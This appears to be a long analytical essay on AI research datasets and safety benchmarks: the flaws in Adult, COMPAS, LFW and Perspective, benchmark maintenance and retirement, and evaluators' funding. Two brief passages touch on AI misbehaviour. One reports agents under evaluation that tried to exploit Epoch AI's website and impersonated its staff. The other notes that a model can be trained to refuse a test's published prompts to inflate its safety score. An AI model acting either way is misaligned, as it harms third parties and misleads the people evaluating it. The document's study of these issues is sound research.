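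Adult is one of the few cases in which a replacement lets us look for a change. Along with their critique, Ding and colleagues released Folktables, a set of much larger datasets from a newer census survey. It includes new tasks, such as predicting employment, public health insurance and long commutes. Simson and colleagues later checked which datasets fairness papers at two 2023 conferences had used:

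| Dataset | Share of uses up to 2021 | Share of uses in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30.0% (84) | 20.3% (13) |
| Folktables | not yet released | 15.6% (10) |
| COMPAS | 24.6% (69) | 12.5% (8) |
| German Credit | 9.3% (26) | 6.2% (4) |

Folktables overtook every dataset except Adult within two years. This suggests that many researchers had used Adult because it was convenient, and were willing to use another dataset once one was equally convenient.

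Researchers' questions barely changed after Folktables was released. The survey behind it collects information on disability, yet Simson and colleagues found only isolated experiments on disability in 2023, and none on religion. If a lack of data had been the main obstacle, one would expect more work on disability by then. Two years is a short time and the 2023 sample is small, so this is not conclusive, but it gives some support to the other explanations that Simson and colleagues offer, including privacy law and the difficulty of treating very different disabilities as one category. There is therefore only partial evidence that the available datasets biased which questions researchers studied.

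Adult is also still in use. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists it first, with 48 studies, followed by German Credit with 37 and COMPAS with 30. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) takes all six of its test tasks from Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset.

A popular dataset may attract research on questions it cannot answer. According to Simson and colleagues, 10 of 22 papers that used German Credit reported extracting each borrower's sex from it, although the dataset does not contain that information. The papers relied on a common misreading of one column, which a published correction had already pointed out. These researchers were clearly interested in sex discrimination and looked for it in the data they had, which is the reverse of agenda bias.

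### COMPAS and the missing cutoff

Journalists at ProPublica compiled the COMPAS dataset for a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The team obtained risk scores from Broward County, Florida, matched them to later arrests, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. The company behind the tool defended it using different measures. The dispute helped start a large body of research on what fairness means, including proofs that some popular definitions cannot all hold at once.

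ProPublica published its data, and fairness researchers adopted the files largely unchanged. Three years later, the economist Barenstein (2019) plotted the dates on which defendants had received their scores and found a mistake, which he explains in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The journalists wanted to know who reoffended within two years, and their arrest records ended in March 2016. They should have left out everyone scored after 1 April 2014, because the records covered less than two years for those people, but they left out only the ones who had not reoffended.

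The file of 7,214 people included 998 who should have been excluded, all of them reoffenders, because the same cutoff was not applied to everybody. This raised the two-year reoffending rate in the file from 36.2% to 45.1%. A reader could easily have taken the higher figure as a fact about crime in Broward County, although about a fifth of it came from a filtering rule.

The error affected some statistics more than others. The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were flagged by the tool, did not change, because the extra people had all reoffended. The false negative rate and overall accuracy changed little. But the error inflated the estimated chance that a person with a high score would reoffend, so any study that relied on that figure contains the same error.

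None of this altered what researchers studied. Their handling of race is a better candidate for agenda bias. Simson and colleagues examined 59 papers that gave enough information to trace the data, and only one kept all six of the dataset's racial categories. Thirty-eight discarded some groups and 20 merged them. Fifty-three of the 59 ended up with just two groups, and none of the 58 that changed the categories kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

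The evidence that ProPublica's dataset biased the research agenda is weak. Researchers who compared only two racial groups dropped other categories that were in ProPublica's files, so ProPublica can hardly be responsible for that choice. Many fairness methods are simpler to apply to two groups, and the data include too few Asian and Native American defendants to give reliable results about them. The boom in work on definitions of fairness is not good evidence either, because a public argument about racism in the courts would have interested people whichever files ProPublica had released.

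Researchers keep using datasets they distrust, such as COMPAS, because earlier work used them. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts several serious criticisms of COMPAS, including that it has no reliable record of who committed crimes, but still uses it so that readers can compare the paper's method with an earlier one. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) uses Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset because they are the field's de facto benchmark. Because these datasets have known problems, it also includes tasks from the replacement for Adult. These decisions are reasonable, but they give later researchers another reason to use the same data.

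### Labeled Faces in the Wild

Unlike fairness researchers, people who worked on face recognition with Labeled Faces in the Wild had no columns for race and sex for several years. A group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released the dataset in 2007, with 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. They gathered the pictures from the web and kept any face that a standard face-detection program could find. The creators' later survey, also titled *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, says that they focused exclusively on verification, or deciding whether two photographs are of the same person.

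The curators' way of collecting faces for Labeled Faces in the Wild produced a lopsided set. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites a 2014 estimate that it was 77.5% male and 83.5% white. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) notes that the original release did not identify people's age, race or gender. Other researchers later paid crowd workers to add those labels. Until then, anyone who wanted to know whether a system worked equally well for Black women would have had to label the faces first. Most people reported a single accuracy figure, such as a well-known system's 97.35% in 2014, with no breakdown by race or gender.

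An overall error rate can hide a very large gap between groups if the affected group is a small share of the test. Suppose a system makes errors on 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of everybody else. If darker-skinned women make up 4.4% of the test, the overall error rate is 2.3% and the system looks excellent, but the rate rises to 8.0% if they make up 21.3%.

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru found that only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government face dataset that was meant to be geographically diverse, were darker-skinned women. They then built their own test set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this set. Buolamwini and Gebru used it to test three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. Among the three programs, the highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned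 women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

The common account that a better dataset exposed what Labeled Faces in the Wild had concealed slightly overstates what happened. Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classification, not verification, so their error rates don't directly measure the accuracy of systems that had scored well on the older dataset. The older dataset also hadn't stopped everyone from asking about race. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study in which face recognition systems of the kind that American police use were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults.

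Poor data appears to have held the question back, though. A US government study of gender classification had to use country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations were in Africa or the Caribbean. Another group concluded in 2012 that ethnicity made no difference, after sorting everyone into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian".

After *Gender Shades*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) released *FairFace*, a set of 108,501 images balanced across seven racial groups. A model they trained on it was more accurate on new photographs than models trained on existing datasets, and its accuracy varied less by race and gender. This is good evidence that the composition of the data affected results. It is less clear that new datasets caused research on bias in face recognition to grow, because public concern about police use of the technology was growing at the same time. Earlier datasets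 were probably unbalanced more because photographs of famous people were easy to find and already had names attached than because of anyone's view of who mattered.

The curators have since warned on the dataset's home page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, that the dataset contains no babies, very few people over 80, relatively few women, and hardly anyone from many ethnic groups. They add that it is too small for firm conclusions about subgroups and that nobody should use it to vet commercial software. They also list photographs labeled with the wrong name, but have left these errors in place and ask users to do the same, because earlier results included them.

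### Toxicity and the Perspective service

In language model research, the closest equivalent to such a dataset is Perspective, a free scoring service that Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google, has offered since 2017. It gives a short text a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Researchers used these scores to label datasets, clean up training data and judge whether language models were safe.

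In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. Of these, 18 were critiques, 83 compared Perspective with other systems, and 140 relied on it as a measuring instrument: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data.

Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. It therefore tends to miss hatred that depends on background knowledge, and to penalise people who quote abuse to condemn it. It also works better in some languages than in others. In one test, it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

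Hartmann and colleagues found papers that used Perspective to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, but measured toxicity and did not mention the difference. The difference can be large, so a paper with "incivility" in its title can be about rude words. On tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's scores agreed poorly with human judgements of incivility. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was at most 0.33 at any cutoff.

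Some developers used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model. Perspective is known to flag African-American English too often, so the filter would remove some harmless text written in it. That could leave the model worse at understanding people who speak that way, and scoring the finished model with Perspective could not reveal the loss.

Jigsaw also retrained the tool, sometimes without announcing it. This let Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) study how published results change when only the measuring instrument changes. For *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, they took RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether models produce toxic text, and rescored it in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic fell by 46%, from 21,744 in the original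 2020 release to 11,676, although the text was unchanged.

They also rescored the outputs in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that ranked 37 language models. HELM scored each model's output when the model was added and kept that score, so the older models had been scored by a stricter version of Perspective. After rescoring, 13 models had a different share of toxic output and 24 changed rank, at least 11 of them only because other models moved. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic share dropped from 10.7% to 9.0%. The rankings changed this much even though HELM had been running for only about six months. The least toxic models barely moved, so much the same models still ranked as safest.

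The same problem can make a new safety method look better than it is. Its inventors usually score their own results with the current version of Perspective and copy the scores of older methods from earlier papers. If the tool has become more lenient since then, the new method appears to reduce toxicity even if it does nothing. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored one recent method, UDDIA, along with the older methods its inventors had compared it with. UDDIA's main toxicity score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it looked worse relative to the older methods than in the published comparison.

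This is strong evidence that Perspective changed researchers' conclusions, but whether it changed their questions is less certain. The tool was free, fast and available in 18 languages, and it beat academic hate-speech models in realistic tests, though it still performed badly. There would have been plenty of research on abusive language without it, because its launch followed a surge in online abuse and came in the same year as a German law that made platforms remove illegal posts. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their argument about how the field became locked in rests on qualitative evidence and a literature search. The evidence of agenda bias is partial, but it is perhaps the best of any case here, because the papers' stated topics differ from what they measured.

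The closure of Perspective may soon provide the missing evidence. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will close on 31 December 2026, with no direct help for users who need to move to another tool. If researchers then start to measure hate speech, incivility and model safety separately, that would suggest that Perspective had been holding them to a single idea of toxicity. If they carry on as before, the result will be harder to interpret, because they could switch tools and still keep the same bias. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released and so copies Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

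### Lists of harmful requests

Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared five lists of harmful requests, all of which take their categories from AI companies' usage policies. These policies mainly set out what customers may not do with a product, so lists based on them probably cover fraud and malware well but neglect ways a company might harm its own customers, such as designing a chatbot that lonely people find hard to leave.

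The composition of a list also affects how much a score means. If a model complies with half of 100 unrelated requests, the usual 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. If the list instead contains 20 requests, each in five wordings, and the model treats every wording alike, the margin is about 22 points, but a reader who sees "100 prompts" will assume the smaller one. And if a quarter of the prompts are about the same crime, a developer can improve the model's score a lot by training it to refuse that one topic.

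Most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed test only for known risks, which loosely matches this pattern. But those benchmarks do not share one source, companies presumably ban things that people already worry about, and it is much easier to write a prompt about a known danger than an unknown one. So far, the evidence that these lists have steered safety research is weak. Better evidence would require a popular list with categories from another source, such as complaints by chatbot users, and a count of what researchers studied before and after they adopted it.

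## The work of keeping a collection valid

A safety test can go out of date even if nobody changes it. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed a benchmark developer who had noticed a rise in bad online advice about drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy. A medical-advice test written before these drugs became popular would still produce scores, but it would miss the problem.

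A collection's maintenance burden is the continuing labour and money needed to keep it accurate, running and relevant. It has at least seven parts:

| Job | What makes it necessary | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Someone finds a wrong answer or label | A dataset's guide lists the codes for "rent" and "own" wrongly |
| Adding cases | New events happen, or old ones come to light | A newspaper reports a wrongful arrest from three years ago |
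| Repairing software | Other programs that the code depends on change | A scoring script stops running |
| Hosting | People and programs download the data | The server bill rises |
| Replacing items | Items leak into training data, or every leading model gets them right | Developers train a model to refuse a test's exact prompts |
| Answering users | Users get stuck or report faults | A researcher cannot find last year's scores |
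| Deciding when to retire | The collection stops being useful, or nobody has time for it | A company closes a leaderboard |

The work of creating a collection ends at publication and depends mostly on how many items there are and how hard they are to write, whereas the work of upkeep depends on how long people use the collection and how fast its subject changes. Suppose a benchmark takes one person twelve months to build and two months a year to maintain. After six years, maintaining it has taken as much time as building it did, but the maintenance usually doesn't earn anyone a second paper.

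The distinction is less clear for an incident database, because adding cases is most of the work. Paeth and colleagues describe cataloguing and labelling incidents as projects they never expect to finish.

### Two editors and a growing workload

Two editors, Atherton and McGregor, maintain the more than 5,000 hand-annotated reports in the AI Incident Database. In 2023 the database had at least four editors, the two staff members and two volunteers whom Atherton and colleagues profiled. Of those four, the database's *About* page lists only Atherton as a current incident editor. It credits Atherton with 3,336 reports, more than half of the 5,866 that the database had received by spring 2026.

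The number of new incidents has grown quickly. Atherton counted 108 additions between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 in Atherton's roundup for May to July. The database numbers its incidents in sequence, and the AI Incident Database had reached number 1828 by mid-November, so the other periods can be worked out from the numbering:

| Period | New incidents | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
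| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | 36 |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 36 |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 49 |
| August to mid-November 2026 | 210 | 60 |

These numbers are a reasonable guide to the editors' workload, because each new incident takes research. Kate Perkins, one of the editors in 2023, found it slow to establish when a harm first occurred and who had developed the system. Janet Schwartz, another editor, often had to find related articles because a report covered only part of a larger story.

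Older entries need work too. Atherton warns that incident titles may change as editors review past records. Two university groups have collected many incidents that are not yet in the database. In 2024, when the database had more than 750 incidents, only 214 had labels from CSET's harm scheme and 188 from Goals, Methods, and Failures. CSET's scheme was partly a demonstration, so the missing labels were not all backlog, but anyone who wanted to analyse harms by type had labels for less than a third of the incidents.

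Hosting became a problem in December 2025, when traffic exceeded what the database's servers could handle for free. McGregor reports that in November the site transferred enough data for nearly 80,000 copies of the database, or about 2,700 a day. McGregor wonders whether AI agents were partly responsible, and they may well have been. Even if all of the year's roughly 400,000 users had visited in November, they would have had to download a fifth of the database each to account for the traffic. That is far more than most people would want to read.

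Curators may also have to protect their websites from AI agents. In the database's incident 1828, agents that the testing firm Trajectory Labs was evaluating in October 2026 tried to exploit Epoch AI's website and impersonated Epoch's staff.

McGregor never meant so few people to do all this. As McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, the plan was for companies and governments to collect and share their own incidents, but eight years later few do. Companies worry that a written record of harm will help people sue them. Governments have long collected security flaws, but collecting evidence that could make powerful companies liable is politically much harder. McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents. This might eventually spread the work, but the database's editors would still have to cover most of its current subject matter.

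### Why developers stop updating their benchmarks

Many benchmarks get far less attention than this after publication. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to.

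The developer who did update his benchmark had more than ten years' experience. He thinks a prompt is valid only until its author shares it, because it will then end up in AI companies' training data. He therefore estimates an "expiration date" for every dataset he publishes and treats benchmark development as a recurring cost.

The others mentioned weak incentives and the time and money that updates would take. One had planned to keep improving his benchmark. He put it online, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, but never found out whether anyone was using it, so he had little reason to continue. Another, who worked on mental health, needed new data that were hard to get. Building the original had taken several rounds of annotation and long group discussions, because even clinical experts struggled to agree on what counted as harm.

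By contrast, participants who worked in industry said they constantly changed their companies' own safety tests in response to user feedback, conversation logs and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. They did not use published benchmarks for this purpose. If their experience is typical, outsiders cannot see the safety tests that get the most upkeep.

These five interviews are useful evidence of why developers stop updating their benchmarks, but almost no evidence of how many stop. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media. Even in a random sample of five, finding four developers who never updated their benchmarks would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from 28% to over 99%, using the standard 95% interval. The study's reliance on self-reports is less of a concern here, because someone who wanted to appear competent would be more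 likely to exaggerate their upkeep than to admit to none.

### What audits of benchmarks and datasets found

*BetterBench*, a larger 2024 study by Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, is more encouraging at first sight. It scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from a literature review and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and others. At least two team members reviewed each benchmark and agreed on its scores. A benchmark could get 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion, and the team considered an average of 10 reasonably good. Maintenance averaged 9.7, compared with 10.7 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 6.1 for implementation, which covers the code and other practical features.

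But the maintenance score depends on only three criteria: whether anyone had checked in the past year that the code worked, whether users had a channel for feedback, and whether the benchmark named a contact person. A benchmark with a contact and a feedback channel would score 10 even if nobody had checked its code for years. None of the criteria covers whether the answers are correct or the items have leaked. The team also favoured widely used benchmarks, which are probably better maintained than most. The benchmarks could therefore average 9.7 even if many were neglected.

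The low implementation score may be more relevant to upkeep. For 17 of the 24 benchmarks, the developers had supplied no easy way to reproduce their original results, and for another four they had supplied only part of one. A curator who took over such a benchmark would struggle to tell whether a repair had changed its scores.

Correcting a dataset does little if people keep using the old version. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024), which draws on experience curating a data repository, describes several such cases. The official description of the German Credit dataset mixed up or misdescribed the categories of eight variables. The statistician Ulrike Grömping traced the original sources and donated a corrected dataset in 2019, but researchers went on using the 1994 version. The Iris dataset, a famous set of flower measurements, circulated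 for years in several versions with different numbers, so the accuracy figures in many published papers are not strictly comparable.

Poor documentation can do more damage than a wrong number. A dataset on liver disorders has a column that its creators added to divide the rows into training and test sets. In many highly cited papers, researchers mistook this column for the diagnosis and trained models to predict it. A curator might have prevented some of these errors by answering one email about the column, which is why Longjohn and colleagues want every dataset to have a named person responsible for answering questions. They also want a new version number for every change.

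Withdrawing a dataset does not reliably stop people from using it. Longjohn and colleagues cite a study of six prominent withdrawals, three of which the creators did not explain. They recommend putting a warning where people used to find the data. Their example was a Papers With Code page that told visitors not to use Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that its creators had withdrawn because of offensive content. Papers With Code closed the year after Longjohn and colleagues published their recommendation.

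### How three collections ended

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, created the Open LLM Leaderboard after its researchers found it nearly impossible to reproduce published scores. They ran each model on the same questions in the same order. According to Latent Space, the leaderboard launched in summer 2023 and quickly became the standard way to compare open models.

By mid-2024 the models' scores were levelling off, and the maintainers replaced the leaderboard with a harder version, introduced in Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. They kept the old results, but not everyone could find them. In a discussion titled *Archive of the last leaderboard*, one user who relied heavily on the old scores for work asked for a copy, even just a spreadsheet. Someone replied that the blog and documentation already explained where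 to look. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* now holds 7,059 datasets.

The second version of the leaderboard lasted less than a year. On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw wrote on Hugging Face that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended other leaderboards maintained by the community, starting with Chatbot Arena. The tests had probably become too easy again. Chatbot Arena could not continue the old series of results, because it ranks models by people's preferences instead of their answers to fixed questions.

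Papers With Code ended with much less explanation. Its owner, Meta, shut it down on about 24 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, which promotes a replacement. Shortly afterwards, CSPaper had found no official notice or explanation from the team. The site's co-creator, Robert Stojnic, had counted more than 1,500 leaderboards covering over 1,000 tasks. Coursera reports that the data are still publicly available, but researchers lost the live results tables, the search by task and the API.

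The closure also made it harder to study the field. Koch's and Ott's teams both used Papers With Code to measure how concentrated dataset use was. Anyone who repeats their work can use the archive up to 2025 but will need a different source for later years. An apparent change in concentration after 2025 could then be real or could result from the change of source.

The third case, SWE-bench Verified, is still available. OpenAI helped select its 500 problems from real software projects in 2024, but said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, dated September 2026, gives two reasons: some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

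Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can correct an old score without knowing the size of both effects. A small lead on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weak evidence that one model was better than another. Studies that rely on the large gains of earlier years are more reliable, since leaks and faulty tests are unlikely to explain most of a rise from a very low score.

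Reuel and colleagues recommend that curators who retire a benchmark tell its users, archive the data, code and documentation, and clearly mark the benchmark as retired. Hugging Face came closest, but one of its users still could not find the old scores. Meta left the data in place but apparently gave no notice. OpenAI explained its decision, but it could not retire SWE-bench Verified for everyone else. As Li and colleagues point out, software developers have conventions for numbering versions and warning users that a program is being retired, but benchmark developers have no equivalent.

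### Disposable tests and long records

Curators could reduce the burden by treating benchmarks as disposable. The developer who gives his datasets expiration dates comes close to doing this. A new test contains no leaked items, can cover new dangers and doesn't depend on ageing code. Replacing old tests is especially attractive for safety, because a company can train its model to refuse a list of published prompts without making it safer in general.

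Replacing a test sacrifices comparability between old and new scores. Suppose the best model of 2024 scored 60% on one test and the best model of 2026 scores 60% on its replacement. If no model has taken both tests, the scores don't show how much AI has improved. Reuel and colleagues mention the same trade-off for tests that change continuously. Longjohn and colleagues still favour such tests because they expect a model with real ability to keep doing well as the items change, and a model that relies on a trick to do worse. These tests help identify the better of two current models, but they do not measure progress over several years.

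Curators can connect an old test to a new one by giving both to the same models. If three models score 40%, 50% and 60% on the old test and 20%, 30% and 40% on the new one, a later model that scores 55% on the new test would have scored about 75% on the old, provided the gap stays the same. This only works while the old test still separates the models. If all three had scored 98% on it, curators could not use their results to convert the later score. The best time to write a replacement is therefore before the old test seems to need one, when the expense is hardest to justify. Curators must also run both tests while the older models are still available, since companies regularly withdraw them.

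Some curators leave errors uncorrected so that results stay comparable, as with the wrong names in Labeled Faces in the Wild. This becomes harder to defend as models approach perfect scores.

An incident database is worth keeping. If its editors stopped work for a year, a successor could search old news for the incidents they missed, as Atherton did for Kosovo, but some articles would have disappeared and much of the research would be harder. Much of the database's value also comes from the length of its record, because its purpose is to stop people from repeating old mistakes.

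For benchmarks, the more sensible compromise is to stop using the old questions but archive them, along with the scores, the code and a note of every version. This takes far less work than keeping a test valid indefinitely. Archiving would not have prevented the Open LLM Leaderboard from saturating, but the leaderboard's archive still lets researchers check what a model scored in 2023 and how that score was produced.

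### How much automation helps

AI can already do part of this work. Repairing software is probably the easiest part to hand over, since agents can now complete programming tasks that would take a person about a week. Labelling is another candidate, because language models matched experts' consistency in MIT's small pilot. Writing good replacement items looks harder, judging by METR's evaluation-design task.

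Automation also needs upkeep. MIT plans to reclassify every report in the AI Incident Database with a newer model and revised instructions. This should improve the labels, but it could change the trends in the tracker's charts even though the incidents are the same. Unannounced updates to Perspective changed models' toxicity scores in a similar way. Somebody has to keep the old labels, compare them with the new ones and explain the differences.

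The work that remains limits the savings. Suppose, hypothetically, that labelling takes up 40% of an editor's time and a language model does 90% of it. The time needed per incident would fall by 36%. But the AI Incident Database went from adding 36 incidents a month to adding 60, so the total work would still be about 7% greater than before (0.64 × 60/36 ≈ 1.07). An editor would need to automate more than this to keep up with growth like that.

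Curators who automate part of the work still have to check the software's output, and that checking can easily become the new bottleneck. Niels, who works on Hugging Face's open-source team, has been rebuilding Papers With Code with AI agents that read papers and generate the leaderboards. For now, he verifies the results himself.

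## Dependence on funders and on access to models

Keeping a collection valid costs money every year, so a curator needs continuing funding. Funding dependence is reliance on so few sources of money or access that losing one would end or reshape the work. It is easy to confuse with a conflict of interest, which means circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will sway a professional judgement. A curator can depend entirely on a funder that has no stake in the findings, and a researcher who owns a few shares in an AI company has a conflict when testing its models even without depending on the company.

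### A catalogue that ran on one contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme is an example of dependence where nobody disputes the findings. It catalogues publicly disclosed security flaws, and security tools around the world rely on the catalogue. MITRE, an American nonprofit, manages the catalogue, but a network of other organisations assigns the identifiers for new flaws, according to CERT-EU's *CVE*.

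The CVE programme's money came from a single $57.8 million contract with the US government, which was due to expire on 16 April 2025. For about a day, the programme seemed about to shut down abruptly. The government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, then used an option in the contract to extend it for 11 months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*. MITRE thanked the security community, industry and governments for their support over the previous 24 hours, in a statement reproduced in Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025).

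Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the CVE contract to remove the looming expiry. Brumfield's sources said that the programme appeared to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. The catalogue still depends on one government, but on better terms. A curator with one reliable funder may well be safer than one with five short grants, at least while that funder's support lasts.

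### Who pays the curators

Epoch AI also gets most of its donations from one funder. Its *Our funding* page lists donations of $70,000 or more. The stated amounts total about $50.1 million since 2022, and $47.8 million of that (96%) came from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. One grant in October 2026 accounts for $22.7 million. The next largest source is the investor Jaan Tallinn, at about $1.2 million, including money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances.

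These totals leave out small donations and income from contracts. Epoch developed FrontierMath for OpenAI, and its other clients have included Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, and when choosing partners it considers whether it would have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. More contract work would make Epoch less dependent on Coefficient, but some of the most likely clients build the models that Epoch tests.

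METR names a wider range of donors. Its first large-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, and its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones.

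This policy makes it harder for METR to hire. Its founder, Beth Barnes, explains that the companies' safety arguments are becoming more complex, so METR needs people who might otherwise work at those companies and has to compete with them.

Unlike METR, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for overseeing them, accepts donations from employees of AI companies. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees. These donations were unrestricted, and none came from the companies themselves. The policy allows Transluce to carry out paid evaluations if it discloses them, but Transluce had not done any by November 2026.

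Transluce's dependence on these donors is hard to judge without knowing how many there are. Losing one would cost Transluce less than 1% of its revenue if 50 Anthropic employees gave equal amounts, but almost a third if one employee gave the whole 32%. The combined 38% may also understate the connection to developers, because Transluce counts only people who worked for a developer when they gave, not former employees.

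Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, has defended such donations. He founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which campaigns for outside audits of AI companies and has accepted money from their current and former non-executive employees. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. This is plausible, since people rarely fund an evaluator they want to fail. But an employee who owns company shares has less to give if a damning evaluation lowers the share price. This conflict of interest matters less for AVERI than for Transluce, because AVERI doesn't carry out audits.

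Coefficient's influence extends well beyond Epoch. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates how much each major funder gives to AI safety as a whole:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million (72%) | $1 billion (56%) |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million (11%) | $350 million (20%) |
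| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million (14%) |
| Others with an estimate | $94 million (17%) | $180 million (10%) |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money appears in more than one row. If they are roughly right, the field is becoming less dependent on Coefficient, partly because of a new funder, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without the foundation, Coefficient's expected share for 2026 would be 65%. AI safety groups that use the foundation's money to reduce their dependence on Coefficient also take on a conflict of interest.

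### The AI Incident Database looks for sponsors

The AI Incident Database faces the same choice with far less money. In January 2026, McGregor appealed for sponsors to help pay for new entries, hosting, software and research. McGregor doubted that philanthropic funds are well suited to maintenance and asked readers to get in touch if this was wrong.

There is some evidence that funders will pay to maintain existing resources. Coefficient has supported Epoch repeatedly since 2022, and in March 2025 it gave $70,000 specifically to improve FrontierMath. But Epoch also regularly produces new research, and donors may be less willing to pay for a database whose main product is another year of entries.

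McGregor instead turned to the governance, risk and compliance industry, whose firms help other companies manage risks and follow rules. These firms already value the database's audience. When McGregor searched Google for the database's address, companies had bought ads that filled the entire first page of results.

The appeal announced a one-year trial with a limited number of independent AI safety and compliance organisations, led by the company Trustible. Sponsors would get early and guaranteed access to incident data, chances to promote their brands, and "direct input into the development of the database".

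"Direct input" could mean suggesting a faster download button or influencing which incidents the editors look for. The second would be a problem even if every entry were accurate. Suppose several sponsors sell software to banks and ask the editors to search more thoroughly for incidents in banking. The two editors have limited time, so they might find fewer cases in schools, and a researcher could later conclude that AI had become more dangerous in banks. Compliance firms also have an interest in a long list of incidents, because it helps them sell their services.

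This is a risk, but there is no evidence that any sponsor has used its position this way. McGregor could reduce the risk by giving sponsors a say over software and data formats but not over which cases the editors include or how they label them. Transluce already has a similar rule against accepting any funding that would give the funder editorial control. Refusing all sponsors could damage the record more if the editors then ran out of money and stopped adding cases.

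### Access to models

Evaluators also depend on AI companies for access to models. Another foundation can replace a lost grant, but only OpenAI can let an evaluator test an unreleased OpenAI model.

Companies also provide free computing credits or tokens, the small units of text by which they charge for the use of their models. METR refuses the companies' money but uses a significant number of free tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. Without them, it would have to raise more money.

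METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports. METR accepted no payment for any of them and produced 12 in partnership with the developers. The three without company involvement all covered models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. METR can also test a closed model independently after its release, but those results come too late to affect the company's decision to release it.

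Access to models can be too limited to be much use. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, sometimes days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testers often had to share a single connection with a usage cap, so they couldn't run large evaluations.

Limits on testing time and the number of test runs make results less precise. If a cap allows the same number of independent runs each week, cutting the testing period from four weeks to one doubles the margin of error, so a tester could easily miss a real difference between two models.

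In Europe, external evaluators' access to models may come to depend less on developers' goodwill. Kahn reports that, under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers of models that could pose systemic risks are expected to give these evaluators free access.

### How dependence could change the record

Funders most clearly influence which projects start. In a call for proposals that closed in 2025, Open Philanthropy offered grants, typically of $200,000 to $5 million, for work on evaluating AI capabilities. New benchmarks had to test AI agents on abilities relevant to global catastrophic risks, such as a threat to billions of lives. A benchmark of whether chatbots discriminate against tenants would have had little chance of funding. A funder's priorities can also influence what governments measure. An earlier call helped produce tests that British and American government institutes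 used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release.

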